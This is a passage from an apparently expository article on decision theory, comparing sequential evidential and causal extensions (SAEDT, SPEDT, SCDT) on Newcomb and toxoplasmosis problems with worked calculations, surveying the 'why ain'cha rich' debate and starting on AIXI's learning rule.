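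In memo, "chooses" ordinarily implements causal decision theory, because the agent's beliefs about everything else stay the same whichever act it considers. An agent in Newcomb's problem that thinks about the predictor first and then chooses will therefore favor taking both boxes, at any depth. To get an evidential agent, the modeler would have to write the probability of each prediction given the act into the utility.

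In September 2026, Chandra and colleagues argued that memo, besides being a tool, suggests what kind of thing a "theory of mind", a person's understanding of other minds, might be. They propose that the theory is the language in which someone could write probabilistic models of other minds. Psychologists have debated the question for decades, and the usual formal answer is that the theory is itself a probabilistic model. But each such model covers a single situation, such as a student looking for a food truck, just as a circuit diagram describes one circuit and not the theory of electromagnetism.

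They give three reasons. First, a network has a fixed number of variables, but people can think about any number of agents and any depth of "she thinks that he thinks". Second, a model of someone in a maze also includes facts about physics rather than minds, such as that walls are solid, and a specialized language can leave these to other parts of the program. Third, researchers can change the language to describe other theories of mind, such as that of a three-year-old who cannot yet represent false beliefs, and state exactly what the child later gains.

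The case rests mainly on worked examples, which show that a language can play this role but are weaker evidence that people's minds contain one. But if the choice rule is part of the theory, an experiment could test its consequences. Someone who understands others through a causal "chooses" should expect a stranger facing Newcomb's boxes to take both, unless the stranger has unusual beliefs about the predictor. Most participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, however, took only one box.

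## Extending both theories to a sequence of actions and percepts

Newcomb's problem and the kitten problem both end after a single choice. Most agents keep acting, and their past actions become part of what they know. Someone who has petted every kitten they ever met has reason to suspect an infection. It is less clear whether merely intending to pet the next kitten also gives them reason to suspect one. Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways to extend EDT to sequences of choices, which treat intentions differently, and only one natural way to extend CDT.

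### A model that includes the agent

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ with a utility u(eₜ). The *history* hₜ is the list of all actions and percepts before step t. A policy π gives an action π(h) for every possible history h, and it never randomizes. There is also a hidden state s, which may influence every action and every percept, and which the agent can learn about only indirectly. The agent's model of all this, called μ, is a program with a loop:

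```
s ← μ(s)
h ← EMPTY
FOR t = 1 TO m:
  a ← μ(a | s, h)
  e ← μ(e | s, h, a)
  h ← h + (a, e)
RETURN(h)
```

Since the number of steps m is fixed, a modeler can write out the loop as a straight-line program with 2m + 1 random draws. Multiplying their probabilities gives

μ(s, a₁e₁ … aₘeₘ) = μ(s) · Πₜ μ(aₜ | s, hₜ) · μ(eₜ | s, hₜ, aₜ).

Any distribution can be factored in this way. Everitt and colleagues also require the factors to follow the causal order, so that the hidden state influences all actions and percepts, and each action or percept influences only later ones. When m = 1, this gives the three-variable graph from the one-step problems.

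The factor μ(aₜ | s, hₜ) makes the model physicalistic. It contains the agent's beliefs about its own behavior, such as how likely it is to pet a kitten if infected. As in the one-step problems, these beliefs need not match the agent's actual choices, which come from π, but they must give every action nonzero probability. Here, this must hold in every hidden state, after every history that can occur in that state.

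Everitt and colleagues point out that an environment containing the agent might even alter the agent's algorithm, so that the agent does not act as planned. They still assume the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent, because they want to study problems that arise from planning rather than from poor modeling.

Conditioning on a very improbable action can mislead an evidential agent, as the example of rare lapses showed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that would take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If the agent conditions on taking that action, it concludes that the rays have damaged it and that it should pay a large sum to be reset. In a sequence, this can happen at every step. Evidential agents still cannot easily drop the requirement. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds learning agents on one of the extensions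 below, needs a similar condition and calls it a "grain of uncertainty".

### Making plans the agent will keep

The agent wants to maximize the sum of its utilities up to a fixed step m, its *lifetime*. The fixed end keeps the sum finite and removes one reason for changing plans. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give an example of an agent without a fixed end. It can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows a little each time the agent waits. The agent cares only about the current step and the next one, so it decides to wait and collect the larger reward at the next step. The same reasoning applies again at that step, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing.

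Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's weighting of future rewards is time consistent if and only if its later weights are a constant multiple of its initial ones. A fixed lifetime meets this condition because steps before the end always count fully and steps after it never count.

A planner can also go wrong by mispredicting its own later choices. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes three kinds of planner, following the economist Robert Strotz. A naive planner chooses the best plan anew at every moment, whether or not it will follow that plan later. A pre-committed planner makes one plan and forces its future selves to follow it. A sophisticated planner looks for a plan that none of its future selves will want to abandon.

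The agents of Everitt and colleagues are sophisticated planners. They work backward from the end:

1. For every history that could precede step m, find the best last action.
2. For every history that could precede step m − 1, find the best action, given the last actions already chosen.
3. Continue in this way back to the present.

To compare actions, the agent needs a value V(h, a) for taking action a after history h and then following its policy π. The policy is optimal and time consistent if π(h) maximizes V(h, a) after every history h, including histories the agent does not expect to reach.

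### Three ways to predict the next percept

All three extensions calculate this value with the same recursion:

V(h, a) = Σₑ p(e) · [u(e) + V(h′, π(h′))].

Here h′ is the history h followed by a and e, and V is zero once step m has passed. The agent adds the utility of the next percept to the value of everything after it, and averages over the percepts that might come. The extensions differ only in the probability p(e):

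| Extension | p(e) | What the agent does to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) | μ(e \| h, a) | Observes the history and the next action |
| Sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) | μ(e \| h, a, π) | Observes the history, the next action, and that all later actions follow π |
| Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) | μ(e \| h, do(a)) | Observes the history, then replaces the draw of the next action by a |

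An SAEDT agent asks what its next action says about the world, and an SPEDT agent asks what its whole remaining policy says. Everitt and colleagues summarize the difference as "what I do next" against "the kind of agent I am". At the last step there are no later actions, so the two agree. (The paper states this for m = t + 1, but two actions remain in that case. The condition should be m = t.)

Expanding the predictions over the hidden state shows where they diverge. For SAEDT, the ordinary rules of probability give

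μ(e | h, a) = Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a).

For SCDT, take the product of all factors up to the next percept and delete μ(a | s, h). The factors for the past and the hidden state multiply to μ(s, h). The agent has observed h, and an intervention on a later action cannot change the probability of h, so dividing by μ(h) turns this into μ(s | h). The result is

μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a).

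The two formulas differ only in the belief about the hidden state, as in the single-choice case. If only one hidden state is possible, SAEDT and SCDT agree.

Both formulas keep the factors for past actions, which are part of μ(s | h). An SCDT agent that petted a kitten yesterday therefore today treats this as evidence of infection, as the evidential agents do. Only the action it is about to take gives it no information about infection.

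### An example with two kittens

Suppose, as an illustration, that the agent meets a kitten on each of two days. It is infected with probability 0.5. Each day, it pets the kitten with probability 0.8 if it is infected and 0.2 if it is healthy. After each choice, an infected agent feels ill with probability 0.5, and a healthy agent always feels well. Petting has no effect on illness. For an agent whose policy is never to pet, the three recursions give these probabilities of feeling ill:

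| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEDT | 0.100 | 0.064 |
| SPEDT | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| SCDT | 0.250 | 0.167 |

On day 1, the SCDT agent uses the original probability of infection, 0.5, and halves it. The SAEDT agent takes its first refusal into account, which lowers the probability of infection to 0.2. The SPEDT agent counts both refusals from the start, so for infection it uses

0.5 · 0.2² / (0.5 · 0.2² + 0.5 · 0.8²) = 1/17 ≈ 0.06.

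In the model, a given agent is equally likely to feel ill on either day. Only the SPEDT row reflects this, and the reason is the chain rule of probability. For two steps, SPEDT multiplies the probability of the first percept given the policy by the probability of the second given the policy and the first percept:

μ(e₁ | π) · μ(e₂ | a₁, e₁, π) = μ(e₁, e₂ | π).

The action a₁ adds nothing to the condition, since π already determines it. The same cancellation works for any number of steps, so the recursion reduces to

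V(h, π(h)) = Σ μ(eₜ … eₘ | h, π) · [u(eₜ) + … + u(eₘ)],

where the sum is over all sequences of remaining percepts. This is the expected total utility given the history and the policy, which is what one would expect from an evidential theory applied to policies.

SAEDT multiplies a first prediction conditional on one refusal by a second conditional on two, so the product does not telescope. In the example, it gives the sequences "ill, ill" and "ill, well" probability 0.05 each, but "well, ill" only 0.014. Among agents that refuse both kittens, however, these three sequences are equally likely in the model, since only infected agents ever feel ill and they do so half the time on each day. Conditioning on an event can rule out some histories, but it rescales all the others by the same factor, so the SAEDT agent could not get these numbers by conditioning on any event.

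They still form a proper probability distribution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs it by keeping the model's prediction of each percept and replacing the agent's prediction of its own actions with the policy. The agent then plans as if it were outside an environment where percept e follows action a with probability μ(e | h, a). Wyeth and Hutter build an agent from the same product of predictions and call its decision rule "somewhat short-sighted", because the agent plans ahead without conditioning on the decisions it intends to make. The SAEDT agent in the example already plans to refuse the second kitten and can work out that refusing will make infection look less likely, but it doesn't use that information until day 2.

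### What conditioning on a policy means

The program has no variable for the policy. At each step, it draws a single action for the history that has arisen. Everitt and colleagues therefore define the condition "π" as the event that each remaining action in the actual history is the one π prescribes given the history so far. The event does not include what the agent would have done after other percepts.

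To see the effect, change the policy in the example. The agent refuses the first kitten, and pets the second only if it felt well on day 1. Leaving out how it feels on day 2, three kinds of history agree with this policy:

| Hidden state | Day 1 | Day 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | refuses, feels ill | refuses | 0.01 |
| Infected | refuses, feels well | pets | 0.04 |
| Healthy | refuses, feels well | pets | 0.08 |

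The probability of feeling ill on day 1 is 0.01 / 0.13, or about 0.08. For an agent known to be infected, it is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, even though infected agents in the model feel ill half the time. Infected agents usually pet kittens, and this policy has them pet only after a good day, so most of the infected agents that follow it have had a good day.

In the expansion over the hidden state, the policy therefore appears twice:

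μ(e | h, π) = Σₛ μ(s | h, π) · μ(e | s, h, π).

It changes both the belief about s and the prediction of the percept once s is known, so SPEDT can disagree with the other two extensions even if there is only one possible hidden state.

Everitt and colleagues describe SPEDT as relying on "thought-experiments" about what the agent would do in situations that mostly never arise, but their definition does not quite match this description. A modeler could match it by having the program draw an action for every possible history in advance, independently given the hidden state, and then conditioning on the complete list of actions. The list would still be evidence about infection, but an infected agent's chance of feeling ill on day 1 would stay at 0.5.

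The definition also requires a finite lifetime. The agent is uncertain about its action at each step, so a policy that covers infinitely many steps typically has probability zero, and conditioning on it is undefined.

### Why an intervention on the policy adds nothing

If an evidential agent can condition on its next action or its whole policy, a causal agent should be able to intervene on either. Everitt and colleagues prove that both interventions lead to the same prediction of the next percept. Intervening on all remaining actions deletes every factor μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) from step t onward. The probability of the next percept is then

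Σₛ μ(s | h) · Σ μ(eₜ | s, hₜ, π(hₜ)) · … · μ(eₘ | s, hₘ, π(hₘ)),

where the inner sum is over all percepts after eₜ. Start with the last one. Only the last factor contains eₘ, and its values add up to 1, so the factor disappears. Now only one factor contains the percept before that, and it disappears in the same way. Repeating this leaves

Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(eₜ | s, h, π(h)) = μ(eₜ | h, do(π(h))),

which is the prediction from intervening on the next action alone. The argument fails for conditioning because the factors for future actions stay in the product. They depend on the hidden state and on earlier percepts, so they do not add up to 1 and their evidence remains.

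Everitt and colleagues conclude that CDT has only one sequential extension, but their proof covers only the next percept, not a whole sequence. By step 2 of the recursion, the first action is part of the history, so SCDT conditions on it as it would on any past action. Leike and Everitt's published code does the same. So while the agent is still considering its first action, SCDT treats that action as an intervention when predicting the first percept and as evidence when predicting the second.

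This can make SCDT behave like an evidential theory. In the two-kitten example, let petting be worth 1 each time and let each day of illness cost 10:

| Policy | SCDT | Intervening on both actions at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pet both kittens | −4.25 | −3 |
| Pet only the first | −5.25 | −4 |
| Pet only the second | −3.17 | −4 |
| Pet neither | −4.17 | −5 |

An SCDT agent does not pet the first kitten. Petting it would not make the agent ill, but the agent foresees that on day 2 it would take the petting as a sign of infection, and this lowers the value that the recursion assigns to petting. CDT was supposed to rule out such reasoning. An agent that evaluates its plan with a single intervention on both actions pets both kittens.

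The single intervention also has a drawback. By day 2, the agent has already taken its first action, and if it treats past actions as evidence, its belief about its health will differ from the one the plan assumed. It still pets the second kitten, but in other problems the new belief could make it abandon the plan. It could avoid this by never treating its own actions as evidence, even past ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes causal planning this way, with an agent that updates its beliefs about the world on percepts but not on actions, so it would learn nothing about its health from having petted kittens, however many.

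CDT therefore also seems to have more than one sequential extension, depending on what the agent may learn from its own past. The test problems of Everitt and colleagues do not distinguish these extensions, because in all of their two-step problems the first action is equally likely in every hidden state and so provides no evidence about that state.

### Why SPEDT does not wish the rain away

Conditioning on a policy appears to give the agent a strange power. Suppose that it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.5. According to the model, the agent takes an umbrella with probability 0.99 if it rains and sings in the street with probability 0.01. If it is dry, it goes for a walk with probability 0.99. Now consider the policy of walking if it is dry and singing if it rains. Histories with rain rarely agree with this policy, so given the policy, the probability of rain is

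0.5 · 0.01 / (0.5 · 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.99) = 0.01.

If the agent hates rain, this policy may have a higher value today than the one with the umbrella, under which the probability of rain stays at 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues raise this worry and answer that most such policies are not time consistent. The agent plans backward, so it first decides what to do after a history in which it has rained. In that history rain is certain and singing would only make the agent wetter, so it chooses the umbrella. When it then evaluates today's options, the umbrella is already part of the policy, and rain has a probability of 0.5 again.

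This prevents the agent from choosing a bad action just to make rain improbable, but the agent can still infer from its response to rain that rain is improbable. If the model gave taking the umbrella a probability of only 0.01, taking it would still be the best response to rain. The time-consistent policy would therefore include an unlikely action, and an SPEDT agent would think rain very improbable today. It might leave its windows open as a result. If the program drew the agent's responses in advance, as in the complete list of actions above, its response to rain would not affect the probability of rain in this way.

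SPEDT is the only one of the three extensions for which time consistency excludes policies with the highest value. Under SAEDT and SCDT, the agent predicts each percept from the history and the next action alone, so planning backward finds a policy that also has the highest value overall. Under SPEDT, the agent's predictions also depend on the rest of the policy, so a policy can look best beforehand and still require an action that the agent will reject when the time comes. Leike and Everitt find such a case in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look into the opaque box.

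Schwarz calls a plan *rationally choosable* if it would be a rational choice from a menu of whole plans, and *rationally implementable* if the agent could rationally choose each of its acts when the time comes. SPEDT, as defined, requires a plan to be implementable even if it is not choosable. A pre-committed agent would follow a choosable plan even if it is not implementable, but it needs some way to bind itself.

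Philosophers disagree about how serious such conflicts are. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), critics have charged both EDT and CDT with dynamic inconsistency. The paper argues that under the assumptions behind these charges, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is also dynamically inconsistent. If so, conflicts between planning and acting do not favor either theory.

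### Copies of the agent

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the sequential model still cannot represent the logical connection between two players who run identical code in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

A modeler could try to include the shared code in the hidden state, as a common cause of both choices. But the model has to give each of the agent's actions a positive probability in every hidden state. Even if the code specifies cooperation, the agent must consider it possible that it will defect while its copy cooperates, so it can be nearly certain that the choices match, but never completely certain. Near-certainty is enough for the evidential agents, which cooperate if they think the choices match with a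 probability of more than 75 percent. An SCDT agent instead assigns the same probability p to its opponent cooperating, whichever action it takes itself. It values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects however closely the choices match.

The modeler could also make the opponent's choice depend directly on the agent's. The two choices then match exactly and an SCDT agent cooperates, but the model wrongly represents the agent's move as a physical cause of the opponent's.

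Functional decision theory would instead intervene on the shared code, which changes both players at once, as replacing the definition of `AGENT` in the simulation program would. MacDermott and colleagues represent this with an arrow from the agent's policy to its copy's. But they point out that nobody yet knows how to find the probabilities for such a graph from observation and experiment, even in principle.

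Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither EDT nor CDT agents are fully physicalistic. The hidden state can contain information about the agent, but the model does not contain the agent's decision procedure. It assigns probabilities to the agent's actions without deriving them from that procedure.

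## What the sequential theories choose in the test problems

Everitt and colleagues compare SAEDT, SPEDT and SCDT on two-step versions of Newcomb's problem and the kitten problem. In the first step, the agent can look into the opaque box, sign a contract or see a doctor, depending on the problem. In the second, it faces the choice from the original problem. In these models, the first action never provides evidence about the hidden state. The values below come from Leike and Everitt's code.

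### Looking into the opaque box

The agent may look into the opaque box for free before it chooses. The box is full with probability 0.5, and the model gives the agent a 99 percent chance of choosing as predicted, whether or not it has looked. There are six policies, with these values in dollars:

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
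| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

An agent that does not look faces the original problem, so the first two rows contain the original values. An SAEDT agent that considers looking expects to find the box full half the time, because the decision to look is no evidence about the contents. Once it has seen the contents, its choice of boxes is no evidence about them, so it would take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Looking is therefore worth $501,000, which is less than taking one box without looking, so the agent does not look and takes one box.

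An SPEDT agent also uses its plan as evidence. The plan to look and then take one box agrees with 99 percent of the histories in which the box is full and 1 percent of those in which it is empty. Given this plan, the box is full with probability 0.99, so the plan is worth $990,000, the same as not looking. But the agent would not carry it out, because after looking it would rather take both boxes. The only time-consistent plan that includes looking is to look and then take both boxes, which is worth $11,000. So the SPEDT agent does not look either.

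An SCDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees. It expects $501,000 with or without looking and is indifferent between the two.

The problem isolates the effect of information that arrives before the choice. This information harms the evidential agents, and they would pay to avoid it. Wells calculates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an evidentialist facing a 90 percent reliable predictor would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Wells's evidentialist reasons like an SPEDT agent, which treats its own disposition to take both boxes after looking as evidence that the box is empty. An SAEDT agent in the model above ignores that evidence when it decides whether to look, so it would pay at most $399,000 with the same predictor. Both agents' willingness to pay conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather free evidence before a decision.

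The rule of taking one box only if it is full is worth $500,500 here, compared with $990,010 in the version by MacDermott and colleagues, whose predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent tends to take one box when the box is full and both when it is empty. The rule matches the agent's tendency equally well in both cases, so it provides no evidence about whether the box is full.

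### Signing a contract before the prediction

In the second problem, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract before the predictor makes its forecast. If it signs and then takes both boxes, it owes another $2,000, which is more than the $1,000 in the transparent box, so even a causal agent prefers to take one box after signing.

The model draws its hidden state before the agent can sign anything, so signing cannot change that state. It changes what the state does. In effect, the hidden state is a provisional forecast, which the predictor replaces if the agent signs:

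```
forecast ← UNIFORM{one, both}
signed   ← UNIFORM{yes, no}
box      ← CASE signed OF
             yes ↦ full
             no  ↦ FILL(forecast)
```

Intervening on `signed` therefore changes the contents of the box, while intervening on the later choice does not. After signing, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $999,000, whatever the provisional forecast was. Subtracting the price of the contract gives the first two rows:

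| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

An SCDT agent signs the contract and takes one box. The evidential agents refuse because they would take one box anyway, so the contract would raise their probability of getting the million only from 0.99 to 1. They would sign only if it cost less than $10,000.

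The problem isolates an action that causally influences the prediction, so the order of events is essential. If the predictor had already filled the box, an SCDT agent would value signing and taking one box at only $200,000, and would refuse. Neal similarly argues that in a proper Newcomb problem, people need ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because their earlier thoughts might have influenced the prediction.

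The amount an SCDT agent would pay for the contract depends on its initial belief about the box. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the box being full, it would pay up to $499,000. At 0.7, it would refuse to pay even $300,000. The agent knows that it will take both boxes without a contract and that the predictor is nearly always right, but SCDT does not let it use its future choices as evidence. If it did use them, it would expect only about $11,000 from refusing and would pay up to $989,000.

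In Leike and Everitt's code, signing the contract also does not change the agent's expected behavior. An agent with a provisional forecast of "both" still takes both boxes with probability 0.99 after signing, so the revised forecast would be wrong half the time. This does not affect the values, because the payoffs after signing no longer depend on the hidden state.

### Seeing a doctor about the parasite

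In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor. The visit removes any parasite but lowers utility by 4. Half of all agents are infected. Without treatment, an infected agent falls ill immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy agent always meets a kitten. As before, infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to utility, and illness subtracts 10. An infected agent that meets a kitten falls ill afterwards, whether or not it pets the kitten.

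For agents that do not see the doctor, the model contains five kinds of history:

| History | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, falls ill immediately | 0.40 | −10 |
| Infected, meets a kitten and pets it | 0.08 | −9 |
| Infected, meets a kitten and does not pet it | 0.02 | −10 |
| Healthy, pets the kitten | 0.10 | 1 |
| Healthy, does not pet the kitten | 0.40 | 0 |

The agents plan backward, so they first consider whether to pet the kitten. Among agents that meet a kitten and leave it alone, the probability of infection is 0.02 / 0.42 = 1/21, so the evidential value of not petting is −10/21. Among those that pet it, the probability is 0.08 / 0.18 = 4/9, so the evidential value of petting is −31/9. Both evidential agents would therefore leave the kitten alone. An SCDT agent uses the probability of infection among all agents that meet a kitten, 0.10 / 0.60 = 1/6. It values petting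 at −2/3 and not petting at −5/3, so it would pet the kitten.

Now consider the decision about the doctor. SAEDT and SCDT agents both expect to fall ill immediately with probability 0.4 and to meet a kitten with probability 0.6. Their best plans without the doctor are worth

SAEDT, not petting: 0.4 · (−10) + 0.6 · (−10/21) = −30/7,
SCDT, petting: 0.4 · (−10) + 0.6 · (−2/3) = −22/5.

Both are worse than paying the doctor's fee of 4. The full set of values is:

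| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Skip the doctor, don't pet | −30/7 ≈ −4.29 | −110/31 ≈ −3.55 | −5 |
| Skip the doctor, pet | −91/15 ≈ −6.07 | −131/19 ≈ −6.89 | −22/5 = −4.40 |

Only an SPEDT agent skips the doctor. It already knows that it would leave a kitten alone, and it uses this as evidence that it is healthy now. To measure the strength of this evidence, it removes the two rows with petting from the table of histories and rescales the rest. The problem isolates the difference between SPEDT and SAEDT, which is that an SPEDT agent uses its future choices as evidence. The two theories disagree only if the fee is between about 3.55 and 4.29.

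However, removing the two rows is not enough to produce the paper's numbers. The formalism requires every history to contain two actions, so Everitt and colleagues give agents that fall ill immediately an additional choice between two actions that do nothing. Each has probability 0.5, and the policy specifies one of them. Conditioning on the policy therefore halves the weight of falling ill immediately, from 0.40 to 0.20. The probability of this outcome becomes

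0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.40) = 10/31,

and the policy is worth

(10/31) · (−10) + (21/31) · (−10/21) = −110/31.

The probability of infection has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.35. (The paper once prints 20/31 instead of 10/31, but uses the correct number in the calculation.)

Without the meaningless action, an SPEDT agent would instead see the doctor. The probability of infection would be 0.42 / 0.82 ≈ 0.51, slightly higher than before, and skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.12. Healthy agents always meet a kitten, while most infected ones fall ill first, so ruling out petting removes more healthy histories than infected ones.

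Sampling every agent's response to a kitten in advance, even for agents that never meet one, would avoid this problem. Among agents that would leave a kitten alone, the probability of infection is 0.2, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. The agent then skips the doctor, as the paper says, even without the meaningless action.

### Which theory wins?

The table compares the choices in all five problems, including the one-step versions. For the doctor problem, the entries about petting describe what the agent would do if it met a kitten, although in the model, agents that have seen the doctor never meet one.

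| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT | Winning choice according to Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes | Indifferent to looking, one box |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box | Refuse, one box |
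| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet | Pet |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | See the doctor, don't pet | Skip the doctor, don't pet | See the doctor, pet | See the doctor, pet |

Everitt and colleagues argue that a decision theory should be judged by "whether you win", meaning whether you get the most utility. By this standard, SCDT agents do worse in all three versions of Newcomb's problem, and evidential agents do worse with kittens. They conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer. SAEDT's failure in the doctor problem is only hypothetical, though, because an SAEDT agent sees the doctor and so gets the same −4 as an SCDT agent.

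Which theory gets "the most utility" depends on how we define it. EDT wins both one-step problems if we compare the average utility of agents who make each choice, and CDT wins both if we compare the averages when someone sets the choice from outside. Counting both one-boxing and petting as winning requires a different measure.

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without defining performance, and suggests measuring it by the average outcome if someone made a whole population follow a given theory, for example through education. Teaching people CDT would not change how many have the parasite, so they would do better by petting kittens. In Newcomb's problem, teaching people EDT would fill their boxes if the predictor examines how they make decisions, but they would do better with CDT if it relies on something that education does not change,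 such as head size. The verdicts of Everitt and colleagues therefore make sense for a predictor that can read an agent's source code.

### The causal theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor had fixed the prizes before anyone chose. Lewis writes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Someone who took both boxes and found $1,000 never had a chance at the million, and would have got nothing by taking one box.

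Wells illustrates the reply with a variant in which the opaque box contains the million if an observer has judged that the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people usually take one box and others usually take both, the one-boxers will be richer. But they would be even richer if they took both boxes, so their wealth does not show that they chose well. An evidentialist can agree about this case, because agents who know their own eye color learn nothing about the box from their choice, whereas the choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about what the box contains.

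The dispute is then about which people to compare. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has a one-boxer and a two-boxer argue over how much each would earn if they played many times. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, the numbers are:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box full as often as a one-boxer expects | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Box full as often as a two-boxer expects | $10,000 | $11,000 |

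The one-boxer compares the average payoffs the players expect, which are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The two-boxer compares the payoffs within a row, where both players have the same opportunities and taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more.

Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* locates the disagreement in when two people face the same choice. The evidentialist Arif Ahmed thinks they do if they have the same information. Schwarz, a two-boxer, thinks everything relevant outside their control must also be the same, including the contents of the box. He admits that neither side can justify its criterion without assuming its own theory.

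Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, also attacks the claim that two-boxers lacked an opportunity. The paper discusses stories in which a person acts for their own reasons, although a hidden mechanism would have prevented them from doing anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual view that such a person had no opportunity to act otherwise cannot use the lack of opportunity to defend two-boxing.

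### Cases in which evidentialists end up poorer

Lewis, who called the debate a standoff, looked for a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards whatever choice is irrational under EDT. He proved that no such problem exists, at least if the agent knows about the reward, because expecting a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational under EDT.

Wells's answer is a two-step problem that does not reward either choice in advance. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which has no effect on the contents. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box and sets a light accordingly:

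| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | Coin toss |
| Invoice in the box | Coin toss | Light off |

The agent sees the light before choosing, unless it pays $2,000 not to see it. Suppose the predictor is almost perfect. If the light is on, paying for the box is evidence that it contains the check, which would bring a gain of $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying for the box is worth about −$3,667 and taking it for free −$4,000. An evidential agent that sees the light therefore pays for the box either way, and loses $2,000 on average.

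Wells's evidentialist foresees this, pays $2,000 to avoid the light, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Since a coin determines the contents, the causal agent's better result cannot come from better opportunities.

SPEDT and SCDT agents behave like Wells's two characters. An SAEDT agent does even worse if, in its model, both forecasts are equally likely and looking is no evidence about them. It then expects the light to be on half the time, so it values looking at about −$333 and avoiding the light at −$1,000. It looks, pays for the box and loses $2,000 on average. The light is on only a quarter of the time for an agent that always pays for the box, but an SAEDT agent does not use its planned payment to predict the light.

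Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells's description could fit four different decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. Weatherson (2024) explains the objection in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* as the claim that the two agents start with different evidence, because they know that they will follow different theories later. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem have different expectations too. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidentialists cannot use their winnings there as an argument either.

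Weatherson adds an example that avoids the objection. A player sees the result of a coin toss and plays Up or Down. A demon that has predicted the player's strategy then tries to guess the result from the move. An evidentialist plays Up on heads and Down on tails. This reveals the result to the demon, and the evidentialist earns 42 on average. Someone who follows a causal theory that Gallow has defended always plays Up and earns 127.

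Most of this advantage comes from a payoff of 400 when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong. If that payoff were positive but below 60, the evidentialist would earn more on average, although both players would choose as before. Their theories disagree only about what to do on tails, where this payoff is irrelevant. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot consistently appeal to their winnings in Newcomb's problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise argues that those winnings do not vindicate EDT, because its success does not carry over to other problems.

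## Agents that learn their environment and their own behavior

The problems so far specify how often the predictor is right and how likely an infected agent is to pet a kitten. A learning agent has to estimate such probabilities from its own history. That history contains its actions as well as its percepts, so the agent needs a rule for what, if anything, to infer about the world from its actions.

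### AIXI learns only from percepts

Marcus Hutter's AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis. An environment ν is a program that takes the history h and the agent's next action a as inputs and gives each percept e a probability ν(e | h, a). Its initial weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so simpler environments get more weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this approach as extending Ray Solomonoff's universal method for predicting sequences to include actions. AIXI predicts percepts with the weighted average of all environments, called ξ, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

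After each action and percept, AIXI updates the weights by the rule

w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a).

In the physicalistic model of Everitt and colleagues, the corresponding rule for a hidden state is

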